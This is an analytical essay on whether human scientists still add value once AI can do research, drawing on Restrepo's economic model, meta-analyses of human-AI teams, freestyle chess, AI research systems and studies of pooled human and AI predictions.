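In Restrepo's model, people earn the value of the compute their work saves, which is a dollar an hour for the soil scientist. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage implies some human work stays valuable but doesn't determine wages or the number of jobs. The soil scientist could afford to do science at a dollar an hour only if she had other income, perhaps from a share in the compute, which Restrepo suggests treating as a public resource.

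Wages could fall suddenly. Biologists earn a premium for their scarce skills as long as only they can do some essential task. If a better algorithm lets AI do the last such task, the premium disappears at once. If AI could already do the task but compute was too expensive, the premium shrinks gradually.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find this much less certain in *Discussion*, a response to his paper. He compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and might lose if it went further.

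In the long run, labour's share of income falls to zero, but wages needn't fall with it. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. In Restrepo's basic model, wages level off while output keeps growing. But when he adds science, each unit of compute produces more as knowledge grows, so work that saves compute becomes more valuable. With β = 2 and compute growing at 20% a year, his equations imply that wages grow at about 10% a year and output at about 30%.

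A common objection to comparative advantage is that compute will become too cheap for human help to matter. Smith replies that no amount of compute would make this happen. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so using AI for its least valuable jobs means giving up increasingly valuable uses elsewhere. The version of Restrepo's model that includes science largely supports Smith, because human work keeps its value and may become more valuable. But Smith's argument is about wages, and the share of new knowledge that human scientists produce can shrink to almost nothing while their wages rise.

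Smith's reply also assumes that AI always has something else worth doing. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens if it doesn't. If there is more compute than problems to use it on, some sits idle, and saving compute has no value. When AI can also work without human involvement, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and only those who can solve problems it can't are still needed.

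Garicano thinks a society can avoid a lasting glut of research compute if turning a vague need into a clear, checkable problem costs less than AI's work on the problem is worth. Suppose preparing a problem costs $30 and AI's attempt at it is worth $100 on average. People then keep preparing problems until compute is scarce again and they have bid its price up to $70 per attempt. Science could run short of questions that are precise enough to work on, even though it has plenty of open ones. But an AI system that can do every research task could also make questions precise enough, probably for much less than $30, so a lasting glut seems unlikely.

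### What else the scientists could do

So far, the mixed society has given up nothing by adding scientists. Restrepo assumes that research skills differ from the skills used in other work, so a scientist who leaves research has nothing else to do. When both societies have equal resources, however, the people who do research in the mixed society have other jobs in the AI-only society.

Suppose the scientists' work is worth 1% of the AI's research compute if they do research, but 3% if they become nurses. If the AI-only society employs them as nurses and puts all the compute this saves into research, it has 103 units of research to the mixed society's 101. With β = 2, it ends up knowing about 1% more. If it puts only a third of the saved compute into research, the two societies end up knowing the same amount. The mixed society ends up knowing more only if research is a good enough use of these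 people's time. Under Restrepo's rule that people should do whatever saves the most compute, they may end up in other jobs.

It might well send theorists elsewhere. Bara adds to Restrepo's model Moravec's paradox, the observation that moving about and handling things is much harder for computers than mathematics or logic. In his numerical example, which he calls a rough estimate, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking. With compute growing at about 22% a year, AI takes over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If the ratio were close to that, a mathematician would free far more compute for mathematics by becoming a plumber than by proving theorems. Experimentalists would have more reason to stay in science, at least where their work is harder to automate than pipetting.

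### Other scarce resources

Human experimentalists need lab benches, though, which robots could use instead. In Restrepo's model, human skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues object that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth regardless of how much work AI can do. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of things like land and energy, but it can't do so instantly.

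Adding human researchers to a society where AI does science can reduce its output if they and the AI share a limited input. Suppose a society has 100 lab benches, and a robot does ten experiments a day at a bench where a person does one. With robots at every bench, the society does 1,000 experiments a day. If ten scientists take over ten benches, it does 910. Comparative advantage can't make up for this if benches are what limits research, because the compute the scientists free up can't be used to run more experiments without more benches.

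Smith acknowledges this problem. His argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is one, but energy and land limit both. He gives the example of horses, which could still pull things when motor vehicles arrived. But they needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them, and other uses of that land and labour paid better. He thinks governments would protect people from the same fate, and that compute would stay scarce anyway because chips are hard to make. But a government that makes sure people can afford food and electricity has no particular reason to reserve research equipment, such as electron microscopes, for them.

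In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell suggests that people may become less productive because nobody invests in equipment for them when equipment for AI earns more. In science, that could mean laboratories with no room for people to stand, or instruments without a display.

Even where people and AI share no equipment, passing work between them takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes this point about work with several steps, and proves that however much better people are at a step, it can still be cheapest to give that step to AI, depending on the neighbouring steps. If AI does several steps in a row, the results may need only one check at the end, while a human step in the middle breaks up the sequence. If the AI needs seven minutes to describe a sample to the soil scientist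 and read her answer, but only six to classify the sample itself, it saves time by not asking her.

### If compute grows slowly

The mixed society's lead shrinks because compute keeps growing, but Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will grow fast enough for Restrepo's long run to arrive soon. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, ten times as much computing power would cost about ten times as much.

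If compute stopped growing when human research was still worth a tenth of the AI's, the mixed society's lead would eventually settle at about 5% with β = 2. AI compute tripled in 2025, which makes an early stop look unlikely, but much of that growth came from buying more chips, and spending can't triple every year for long.

Better algorithms could make up for slower chips, but they would also make human scientists less valuable. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute to train language models. If the compute needed to replace a scientist fell by that factor, her contribution would fall with it, even if nobody built another chip. Restrepo assumes that this compute requirement, α, eventually stops falling. If it kept falling, the society with both human and AI researchers would lose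 its lead even with a fixed amount of compute.

Automating a task also isn't always worthwhile just because it's possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a study's estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The AI-only society would have to use AI for such tasks anyway, leaving fewer resources for other research until AI became cheaper.

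### Work that people want a human to do

The definition of AGI may also be too broad. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement, so no amount of compute can replace an athlete. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas calls such work the "relational sector", in which part of a product's value is that a human helped make it. Restrepo doubts that such work could hold back growth, and Thompson and colleagues largely agree, since an economy can keep growing if AI can do enough of the other tasks.

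Most research results are equally useful whether a person or an AI system produced them. A vaccine protects people equally well whoever designed it. People might still admire a discovery more if a human made it, as they admire a sprinter more than a motorbike, but that doesn't make it more useful.

Research on people may be an exception, because participants can choose whom they talk to. Someone might tell a human interviewer about an illness or a crime but refuse to tell a machine. If AI couldn't persuade them even with more compute, then it couldn't do every research task, and a society with only AI researchers would never learn what they had to say.

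## Do humans working with AI do better than AI alone?

Restrepo's model adds human work to AI's work, so a scientist who joins in can't make the AI's results worse. In experiments, people often do. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 55% of the time, and an AI system on its own was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69% of the time.

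People working with AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Only the second result matters for comparing the two societies, because scientists in the mixed society would have AI anyway, so they help only if they improve on what it would have done without them.

### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, including the hotel-review experiment. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis compares 370 results from these experiments using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5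 means a difference of 5 points.

Teams of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.64 on average. But they fell short of whichever partner was better alone by 0.23, so on average there was no human-AI synergy. (This baseline is slightly harsh, because the better of two noisy scores is usually a bit lucky.) The results varied a lot with the task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of human or AI alone (g) |
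|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Humans were better alone | +0.46 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

The last figure comes from only 34 results, and the true value could easily be zero.

In more than 95% of the human-AI teams, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. A person in that position changes the result only by overriding the AI, so

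change in accuracy = share of answers overridden × (human accuracy on those answers − AI accuracy on those answers).

Suppose people overrode the AI on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews. For accuracy to fall from the AI's 73% to 69%, they must have been right on 8 of those 20 and wrong on 12. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. The researchers who ran the hotel review experiment also had people classify pictures of birds, with the same instructions and an AI that was also 73% accurate. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI, which was better than either alone.

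The people who read hotel reviews may still have known things that the AI didn't. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two was right on 88% of the reviews, but the people couldn't tell which one was right when they disagreed with the AI.

Correcting an AI's mistakes gets harder as the AI improves. When there are two possible answers, overriding the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases a person chooses to override. If the AI is wrong 27% of the time overall, the person has to find cases where its error rate is about twice the average, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, the rate in those cases has to be more than fifty times the average.

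In nearly all of these experiments, people selected and evaluated what the AI produced, and this made the results worse when the AI was the better judge. That is a problem for a popular proposal in which AI produces hypotheses, plans and code, and scientists select and evaluate them. The computer scientist Chenhao Tan (2025) argues for this approach in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, partly because nobody can hold an AI system accountable for choosing what to study. Accountability may still be a good reason to give people the final word.

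### Newer experiments

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older programs that classified or predicted things. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. Teams of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

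Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show whether AI helps people, but they can't be used to compare people working with AI to AI alone, so most of the research on working with AI doesn't address this question. The 54 also tested AI systems older than the current ones, because the analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments and peer review takes months.

Medical diagnosis is one of the fields where researchers have compared humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and they scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the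 doctors, presumably because they didn't follow enough of its suggestions. However, somebody had already examined these patients and written down what mattered, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

In the mixed society, AI does most research better or more cheaply than people, so if scientists reviewed everything it did, the result would probably be closer to the −0.54 for experiments where the AI was better than to the positive result for creative tasks in 2024. Research does involve creating things as well as choosing between them, but the creative-task experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, when people were often better than AI at creating things.

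Humans and AI can divide up the work without either overruling the other. The soil scientist, for example, classified samples while the AI system checked proofs. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave humans and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those teams beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments this could be chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better relative to the better partner when they divided up the work, though they didn't necessarily beat that partner. The finding is exploratory, since the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Still, it fits the theory of comparative advantage, and it suggests that a society with human scientists should mostly keep them from intervening in the AI's work.

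The experiments also differ from scientific work in who takes part. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of 53 experiments, found that most paired one human with one AI system, typically to play games, classify objects, or do aviation, military or space tasks. Few participants in such experiments have much practice with the system they are using. A scientist who had worked with the same AI for years might know much better when to overrule it.

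### Chess teams

Chess players have had that kind of practice. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. Kasparov explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), an essay in the New York Review of Books, that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

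In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which was open to humans, computers and any combination of them. Several grandmasters entered with computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. They were far weaker players than the grandmasters but were skilled at getting the programs to look more deeply at the right positions. According to Garry Kasparov, who had lost to a computer as world champion eight years earlier, teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers in the tournament.

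It is much less certain when people stopped helping chess programs play better. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in November 2013 that this point might be approaching. A year later Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that human-computer teams had won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and computers alone had won 42. This is weak evidence that people still helped, because the totals depend on how many of each took part and what hardware they used. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The match showed that a program could do without human chess knowledge, but it didn't test human-computer teams, because no person was helping either program.

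Some later evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use computers. By the early 2020s, nearly all top-level games ended in draws. If human judgment still made a large difference, the players with the best judgment should have won more often. People therefore probably stopped adding measurable strength sometime between the mid-2010s and the early 2020s. I don't know of a controlled experiment that narrows this range.

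The draws also make chess a misleading guide to science. If both sides play almost perfectly, nobody can do better than a draw, so even a good human idea can't improve the result, whereas science has no such limit. A chess team also works on one game at a time, while a scientist and an AI system can work on different problems.

Chess was easy for machines to learn because it has fixed rules and a final score. AlphaZero could play millions of games and find out who won each. An AI system can't run a million clinical trials, and no one can score a new theory on the day it appears. This could keep human judgment useful in research for longer than in chess. But people need feedback too. Freestyle players could learn from every defeat which interventions had been mistakes, while a scientist who overrules an AI system may never find out whether the idea she rejected would have worked.

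Mathematics is the part of research most like chess, because a computer can check a proof. It is therefore where the history of chess is most likely to repeat itself. If it does, mathematicians working with AI will do better than AI alone for some time after AI becomes better than them at proving theorems. That period could be far shorter than it was in chess, because AI has improved faster than chess programs did.

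### A theorem from November 2026

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 23, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that always finds it in linear time, meaning that twice as many possible links take about twice as long. They already had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices, and one without random choices that was very slightly slower than linear.

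In the paper, the three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to AI, specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* and adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

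Verification would have added a lot if the proof had been wrong, but a second AI system or a proof checker could also have looked for mistakes. It is harder to tell what simplifying and clarifying the proof added. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes what can happen when that work isn't done. In October OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. A proof checker had certified it, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She had to ask Astra to piece together a central claim from statements scattered through the text.

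Others soon built on the spanning-tree paper. It showed that the number of comparisons between costs grows linearly, but left open how large the number is. An explicit limit of 944 comparisons per link followed, and *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) reduced this to 5.824 before the end of the month. It also proved that some large networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link, where the previous general minimum was a half. Zadeh's algorithm adapts a central step from the November 23 paper. If the clearer text made that step easier to find and reuse, its authors added useful knowledge even though AI had the main ideas. But an AI system might have extracted the same step from its own untidy proof, and nobody has tested this.

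The three researchers also decided to give Astra the problem. That decision mattered less because the problem was famous, and an AI system told to work through well-known open problems would have reached it.

### What people did in three AI research systems

In 2026 Nature published papers on several systems that do larger parts of the research process, including two on May 19. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that work on a goal a scientist describes in ordinary language. The agents search the literature, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals. According to Google DeepMind (2026), they also rank the hypotheses in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, as new information comes in. In one project Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat leukaemia. Scientists set the goal, specialists helped choose which suggestions to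 test, and people tested them on cells in the laboratory.

Robin, the other system, looked for a treatment for a common cause of blindness, the dry form of age-related macular degeneration. It proposed the hypotheses and experiments and analysed the data. People chose the disease, did the physical experiments and gave Robin the results. Robin then suggested follow-up experiments, which identified possible new drug targets, according to a Nature Asia press summary (2026). Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes the results for both diseases as preliminary, since they come from cells rather than patients.

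Both teams emphasise that their systems are meant to work with researchers and that a scientist would always be involved. This describes how they intend the systems to be used, but doesn't show that the science would be worse without the scientist. The clearest human contribution is the laboratory work. Neither system could handle the cells, so human labour was a bottleneck of the kind in Benjamin Jones's model. The choice of drugs to test is a better example of human judgment. Measuring the value of that judgment would also require testing the drugs that the system ranked highest but the specialists did not choose.

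The third system, the AI Scientist, works on machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how it comes up with an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, and writes and reviews a paper. People built the system, gave it a broad topic and picked three of its manuscripts to submit to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One of the three scored above the average threshold for acceptance. The workshop's standard was well below the main conference's, so this shows that AI could do a modest piece of research nearly alone, but not whether a researcher working with the system would have produced something better.

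The developers also found that the system did better with more computing resources. So for a fair comparison on the same budget, a human partner would have to improve the results more than spending her salary on computing would.

People may also struggle to keep up with what AI produces. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reports on teams who had to write an empirical paper against a deadline with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it, and because each researcher worked with AI in private sessions, their teammates lost track of what had been done and why. The paper proposes tools that connect these sessions and show where team members disagree. An AI-only society would need such tools less, since its agents can pass on complete records of their work. However, thousands of agents could still produce more than other agents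 had time to check.

### Ideas and execution

In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tries to measure which parts of economics research people do better than AI, which would help in deciding how to divide the work. He compared 912 AI-written papers with 41 papers by humans from two leading journals. The AI papers come from a University of Zurich project in which AI finds a policy question, collects and analyses data, and writes up the results. In the project's own head-to-head comparisons, judged by an AI, the human papers had won 83% of the time.

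Li assessed the papers' ideas and execution separately. For the ideas, a language model summarized each paper's question and approach in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated how likely each idea was to be "exceptional", meaning good enough for one of the top journals. The average estimate was 47% for the human papers and 17% for the AI papers. For execution, another AI model scored the full papers on six criteria. Scores averaged 4.38 out of 5 for the human papers and 3.84 for the AI papers.

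The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes 71% of the overall difference to ideas and 29% to execution, which matches each gap's share of their sum. Within execution, AI did worst at explaining why an effect occurs, and about as well as humans at checking whether a result holds under different assumptions.

This is weak evidence for having humans supply ideas and AI carry them out. No human economist graded any of the work. The models that judged ideas were trained to predict which journals publish what, so they may underrate good questions that editors aren't used to seeing. They also disagreed about how good the ideas were in absolute terms, with one giving the AI papers an average 31% chance of being exceptional and the other 2%.

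The comparison also sets everything the AI project produced against a small number of human papers that had passed peer review at selective journals. An AI-only society wouldn't need its average paper to be good. Seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. At that rate, a system that wrote 10,000 papers would produce about 77 such papers, and the grading models could find them for little money if their scores were reliable. Otherwise, many of the 77 would be papers the models had overrated.

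Part of the gap in ideas may come from how the project was set up. About 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares how outcomes changed for people affected by a policy and for people who weren't. The project's software looks for policy changes that suit this method, so the same AI models might have produced more varied ideas with different instructions.

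### The missing trials

Li compared human papers with AI papers but had none in which a human supplied the idea and AI did the rest, so his comparison can't show whether that division of labour works. The case studies of AI research have a similar gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and an author of one of the original papers reviewed what the agents wrote. This is a good way to judge the agents' work, but two case studies can't show how much a human partner would have added.

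No trial has yet given the same open research problems to AI systems with and without human partners. A fair trial would need to give both groups equal budgets, so if a scientist costs $10,000 a month, the AI-only group should get an extra $10,000 of compute. Both groups would also have to keep their results secret until both had finished, and the judges shouldn't know which group produced each result.

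Such a trial would need about 300 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting whether human partners changed the quality of the results by 0.23 standard deviations, the size of the average shortfall in the 2024 meta-analysis. Giving every problem to both groups would reduce the total to perhaps 150. A single laboratory couldn't do this for drug discovery, but a few mathematics departments could do it for moderately difficult open problems, where a proof checker would show which solutions were correct.

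Software for smaller trials already exists. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for running live experiments with any number of humans and AI agents, and for sharing the set-up so that other laboratories can repeat them. Researchers could use it to test single steps of research, such as choosing which of twenty hypotheses to pursue. In longer trials, they would also have to track the results for some years after the work ended, since the drug candidate or theory that judges rate highest may turn out to be useless.

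## Do human scientists bring ideas that AI would miss?

In a trial like that, the human partner has to improve the AI's work on a problem. A scientist can also help by working separately. Even if she is worse than AI at every part of research, she may make different mistakes or try something that no AI system would.

### Why variety helps

Suppose a new alloy melts at 1,000°C, and a laboratory asks three scientists and three AI systems to predict its melting point. The scientists predict 900, 1,020 and 1,110, so they are off by 77 degrees on average. The AI systems predict 1,040, 1,050 and 1,060, so they are off by 50 on average. But the average of the scientists' predictions is 1,010, which is off by 10, because the low prediction cancels most of the error in the high ones. The average of the AI predictions is still off by 50, because all three are too high.

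The aggregation gain is the average error of a group's members minus the error of their pooled prediction. Here it is 67 degrees for the scientists and zero for the AI systems. Averaging all six predictions gives 1,030 degrees, so adding the scientists' predictions to the AI pool cuts its error from 50 degrees to 30.

Variety also helps when researchers are looking for a solution. Suppose the only approach that will solve a problem looks unpromising, and each of 100 researchers has a 2% chance of trying it. If they choose independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will try it. If they all follow the same hunch, the chance is still 2%.

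### Predictions from 73 researchers and 25 AI models

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, tested whether researchers are more varied than AI models. (Ke Li, of the business school INSEAD, is not the Li who compared economics papers.) The test was about academic writing on racial and gender inequality. The team took tens of thousands of papers from 2005 to 2021 and recorded 13 facts about each one, such as its field, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them. They then used a machine-learning program to find the five facts that best predicted whether a paper discussed racial inequality, and whether each made this more or less likely. Statisticians call the effects of single facts main effects. The effect of one fact can also depend on another, which is called an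 interaction, and the program found the three strongest among the 78 possible pairs. The team did the same for gender inequality.

Thirteen professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 AI models tried to predict what the program had found. A correct pick earned a point if its direction was also right and lost a point if the direction was wrong. The score was the total divided by the number of picks, so it lay between −1 and 1, and random guessing would score zero on average. The team also pooled predictions by averaging the picks of everyone in a group, then measured how closely the average matched the program's result.

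| Task | Average person | Average AI model | Pooled people | Pooled AI models | People's gain | AI models' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, main effects | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 | 0.173 | 0.059 |
| Gender, main effects | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.069 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 | 0.220 | 0.128 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

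Individually, the AI models did as well as the people on one task and better on two. On the fourth, neither group did better than chance, and the 17 people who had published on racial or gender inequality scored 0.118. Pooling predictions helped the people more, and they overtook the AI models on both main-effect tasks. However, only the difference for race is statistically significant, and the team added the pooling analysis after registering its plans. The evidence that the people were more varied is much stronger. Their predictions and errors differed from one another more than the AI models' did on all four tasks, by 86% on average.

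The scoring rule implies a simple relation between variety and pooled accuracy:

pooled accuracy = average accuracy / √(1 − D + D/n).

Here n is the size of the group and D is its diversity, which is zero if everyone makes the same picks. For the main effects of race, D was 0.51 for the people and 0.24 for the AI models. With those values, the formula reproduces the pooled scores in the table. It also shows that adding more AI models of the same kind would have barely helped, since the 25 models already scored 0.475 and an unlimited number would have scored 0.478. Three people picked at random would have scored about 0.51. But on the interactions for race, even an unlimited number of people would have scored below 0.4, well behind the AI models, because their variety couldn't make up for their much lower individual accuracy.

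The closest test of whether a mixed society would predict better is to pool the people with the AI models. Li and colleagues leave this to future research, and suggest that several people with one strong AI model may do best. But their figures already give a minimum score for a combined pool. If the people and the AI models each get half the weight, the combined score can't be lower than a weighted average of the two pools' scores. For the main effects, this minimum is 0.52 for race and 0.71 for gender, which is better than the AI models' 0.475 and 0.693, so adding people would have helped on both tasks. For the race interactions, the minimum is 0.47, which is below the AI models' 0.528, so adding people could have made the prediction worse.

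The people spent 2.7 hours each on the survey, or about 200 hours in total. An AI-only society could spend the money those hours would cost on something more useful than extra copies of the same models, such as web search and other tools, which the AI models in this study couldn't use.

Pooling didn't correct the mistakes that nearly everyone made. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it. Only six picked the share of Asian authors as a predictor of writing on gender. Both people and AI models seem to have assumed that facts about race predict writing on race and facts about gender predict writing on gender.

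### Theories and how they changed

Each contributor also wrote theories to explain their predictions and drew diagrams of the causes of the main effects. The AI models' theories were more elaborate. Their diagrams had about seven causal paths and about five hidden causes that weren't among the 13 facts, compared with five paths and two hidden causes in the people's diagrams. The AI models' explanations were also more than twice as long. But more complex theories didn't come with more accurate predictions among either the people or the AI models.

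Two professors and an AI model rated theories without knowing who had written them, and all three preferred the AI models' work. The AI rater, which scored every theory, gave higher scores to those with more causal paths. This is a problem for any society that chooses theories by how good they sound, and the AI-only society would have the most elaborate theories to choose from.

The people's theories were also more varied. Li and colleagues used software that places texts with similar meanings close together. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the AI models' theories fell into one dense cluster, compared with 10% to 32% of the people's. The rest of the people's theories were scattered around that cluster. The study didn't test whether any of the scattered theories contained a valuable idea that the AI models had missed.

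After seeing the program's results, both the people and the AI models could revise their theories. The AI models changed theirs 42% more than the people did, measured by the change in meaning, and added even more causal paths. But they changed their theories about as much when their predictions had been good as when they had been bad, whereas people made larger changes when their predictions had been worse. The team suggests that the AI models may have been writing a new explanation from a longer prompt rather than correcting an old one. The people's theories became more alike after they had all seen the same evidence, but remained far more varied than the AI models' theories.

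All of this evidence comes from one topic. The program found correlations, so a theory could be right about causes and still score badly. Most of the doctoral students came from other fields, such as operations management and computing, and nobody was paid for accuracy. The 25 AI models also weren't fully independent of each other, because 14 came from OpenAI or Anthropic and several were the same model at different settings.

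### Does a mixed pool do better?

Several studies pooled people with AI on other problems. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that pooling doctors' diagnoses with those of five language models gave more accurate results on written cases than either group alone. But in Goh's experiment above, doctors who could consult GPT-4 gained very little. Pooling may work better because nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) also found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 members beat all-human and all-AI groups, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

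How people's and AI's judgments are combined also matters. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, people and language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments. The models were better on average, but adding a person to a team of models always helped when more confident answers got more weight. Without that weighting, adding a person didn't always help.

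However, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a case where adding a person's forecasts to an AI model's made them less accurate. People and AI models forecast how new business ventures would fare. Pooling the best person's forecasts with the best AI model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the AI model's alone. Pooling the forecasts of all 20 AI models also did worse than using the best model alone.

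Such differences are what one would expect if the value of a second opinion depends on both its accuracy and its independence. For numerical predictions with no overall bias, giving a person's prediction some weight helps only if

correlation between her errors and the AI's < AI's typical error / her typical error.

If a scientist's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, averaging in her estimate helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. With zero correlation, the best weighting reduces the AI's typical error by 11%. If her errors are ten times as large, the reduction is only 0.5%, even with zero correlation. Human variety therefore helps less as AI gets more accurate, no matter how different people remain.

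People can also make predictions together in a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome, watch the price and change their minds. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a group of language models did much worse than such a market, although earlier work had found that language models could match people who each gave a single forecast. The market's traders had the advantages of specialist knowledge and repeated interaction. AI agents could also trade with each other, so only the specialist knowledge is clearly an argument for involving people.

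### Scientists who use AI

The scientists in a mixed society would presumably use AI themselves, which could make them less varied. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to find the 310,957 papers that relied on AI, then placed papers on a map where similar papers are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, so research on a popular topic was less likely to grow into a connected field.

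Individual scientists still had good reasons to use AI, since those who did published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. The narrowing of research seems to come from the availability of data, because AI work was concentrated in areas that already had plenty of it. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are often scarce, may get less attention.

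This is weaker evidence for the value of human scientists than it looks. People chose the topics of these papers, mostly before today's language models existed, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the difference. A narrowing of 4.63% is also small, and AI might cover more topics overall by producing far more papers. The study does suggest that involving human scientists isn't enough to keep science varied if they all have the same reasons to work on topics with plenty of data.

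In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans models how AI changes what scientists attempt. He places research questions along a line, like doses of a drug. If scientists know what 10 mg and 50 mg do, they can make a reasonable guess about 30 mg, but 100 mg lies beyond the frontier of what is known. In the model, AI perfectly answers every question between two known answers if those answers are close enough together. It can't go beyond the frontier, so a scientist decides how far past it to work.

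Let d be the distance she goes. Without AI, her discovery is worth d − d²/6 in suitable units, for distances up to 3. The second term is there because a wider gap leaves more uncertainty about the questions inside it. If AI can fill the whole gap, the discovery is worth the full d. When research costs almost nothing, four cases show the pattern:

| Widest gap AI can fill | How far the scientist goes | Value of her discovery |
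|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scientist ignores the weakest AI, because a discovery it could use would be worth only 1. Compared with having no AI, she becomes less ambitious with moderately capable AI and more ambitious with very capable AI. The less ambitious discovery is still the more valuable one, because AI fills the gap behind it perfectly. If research is expensive enough, AI never makes her less ambitious.

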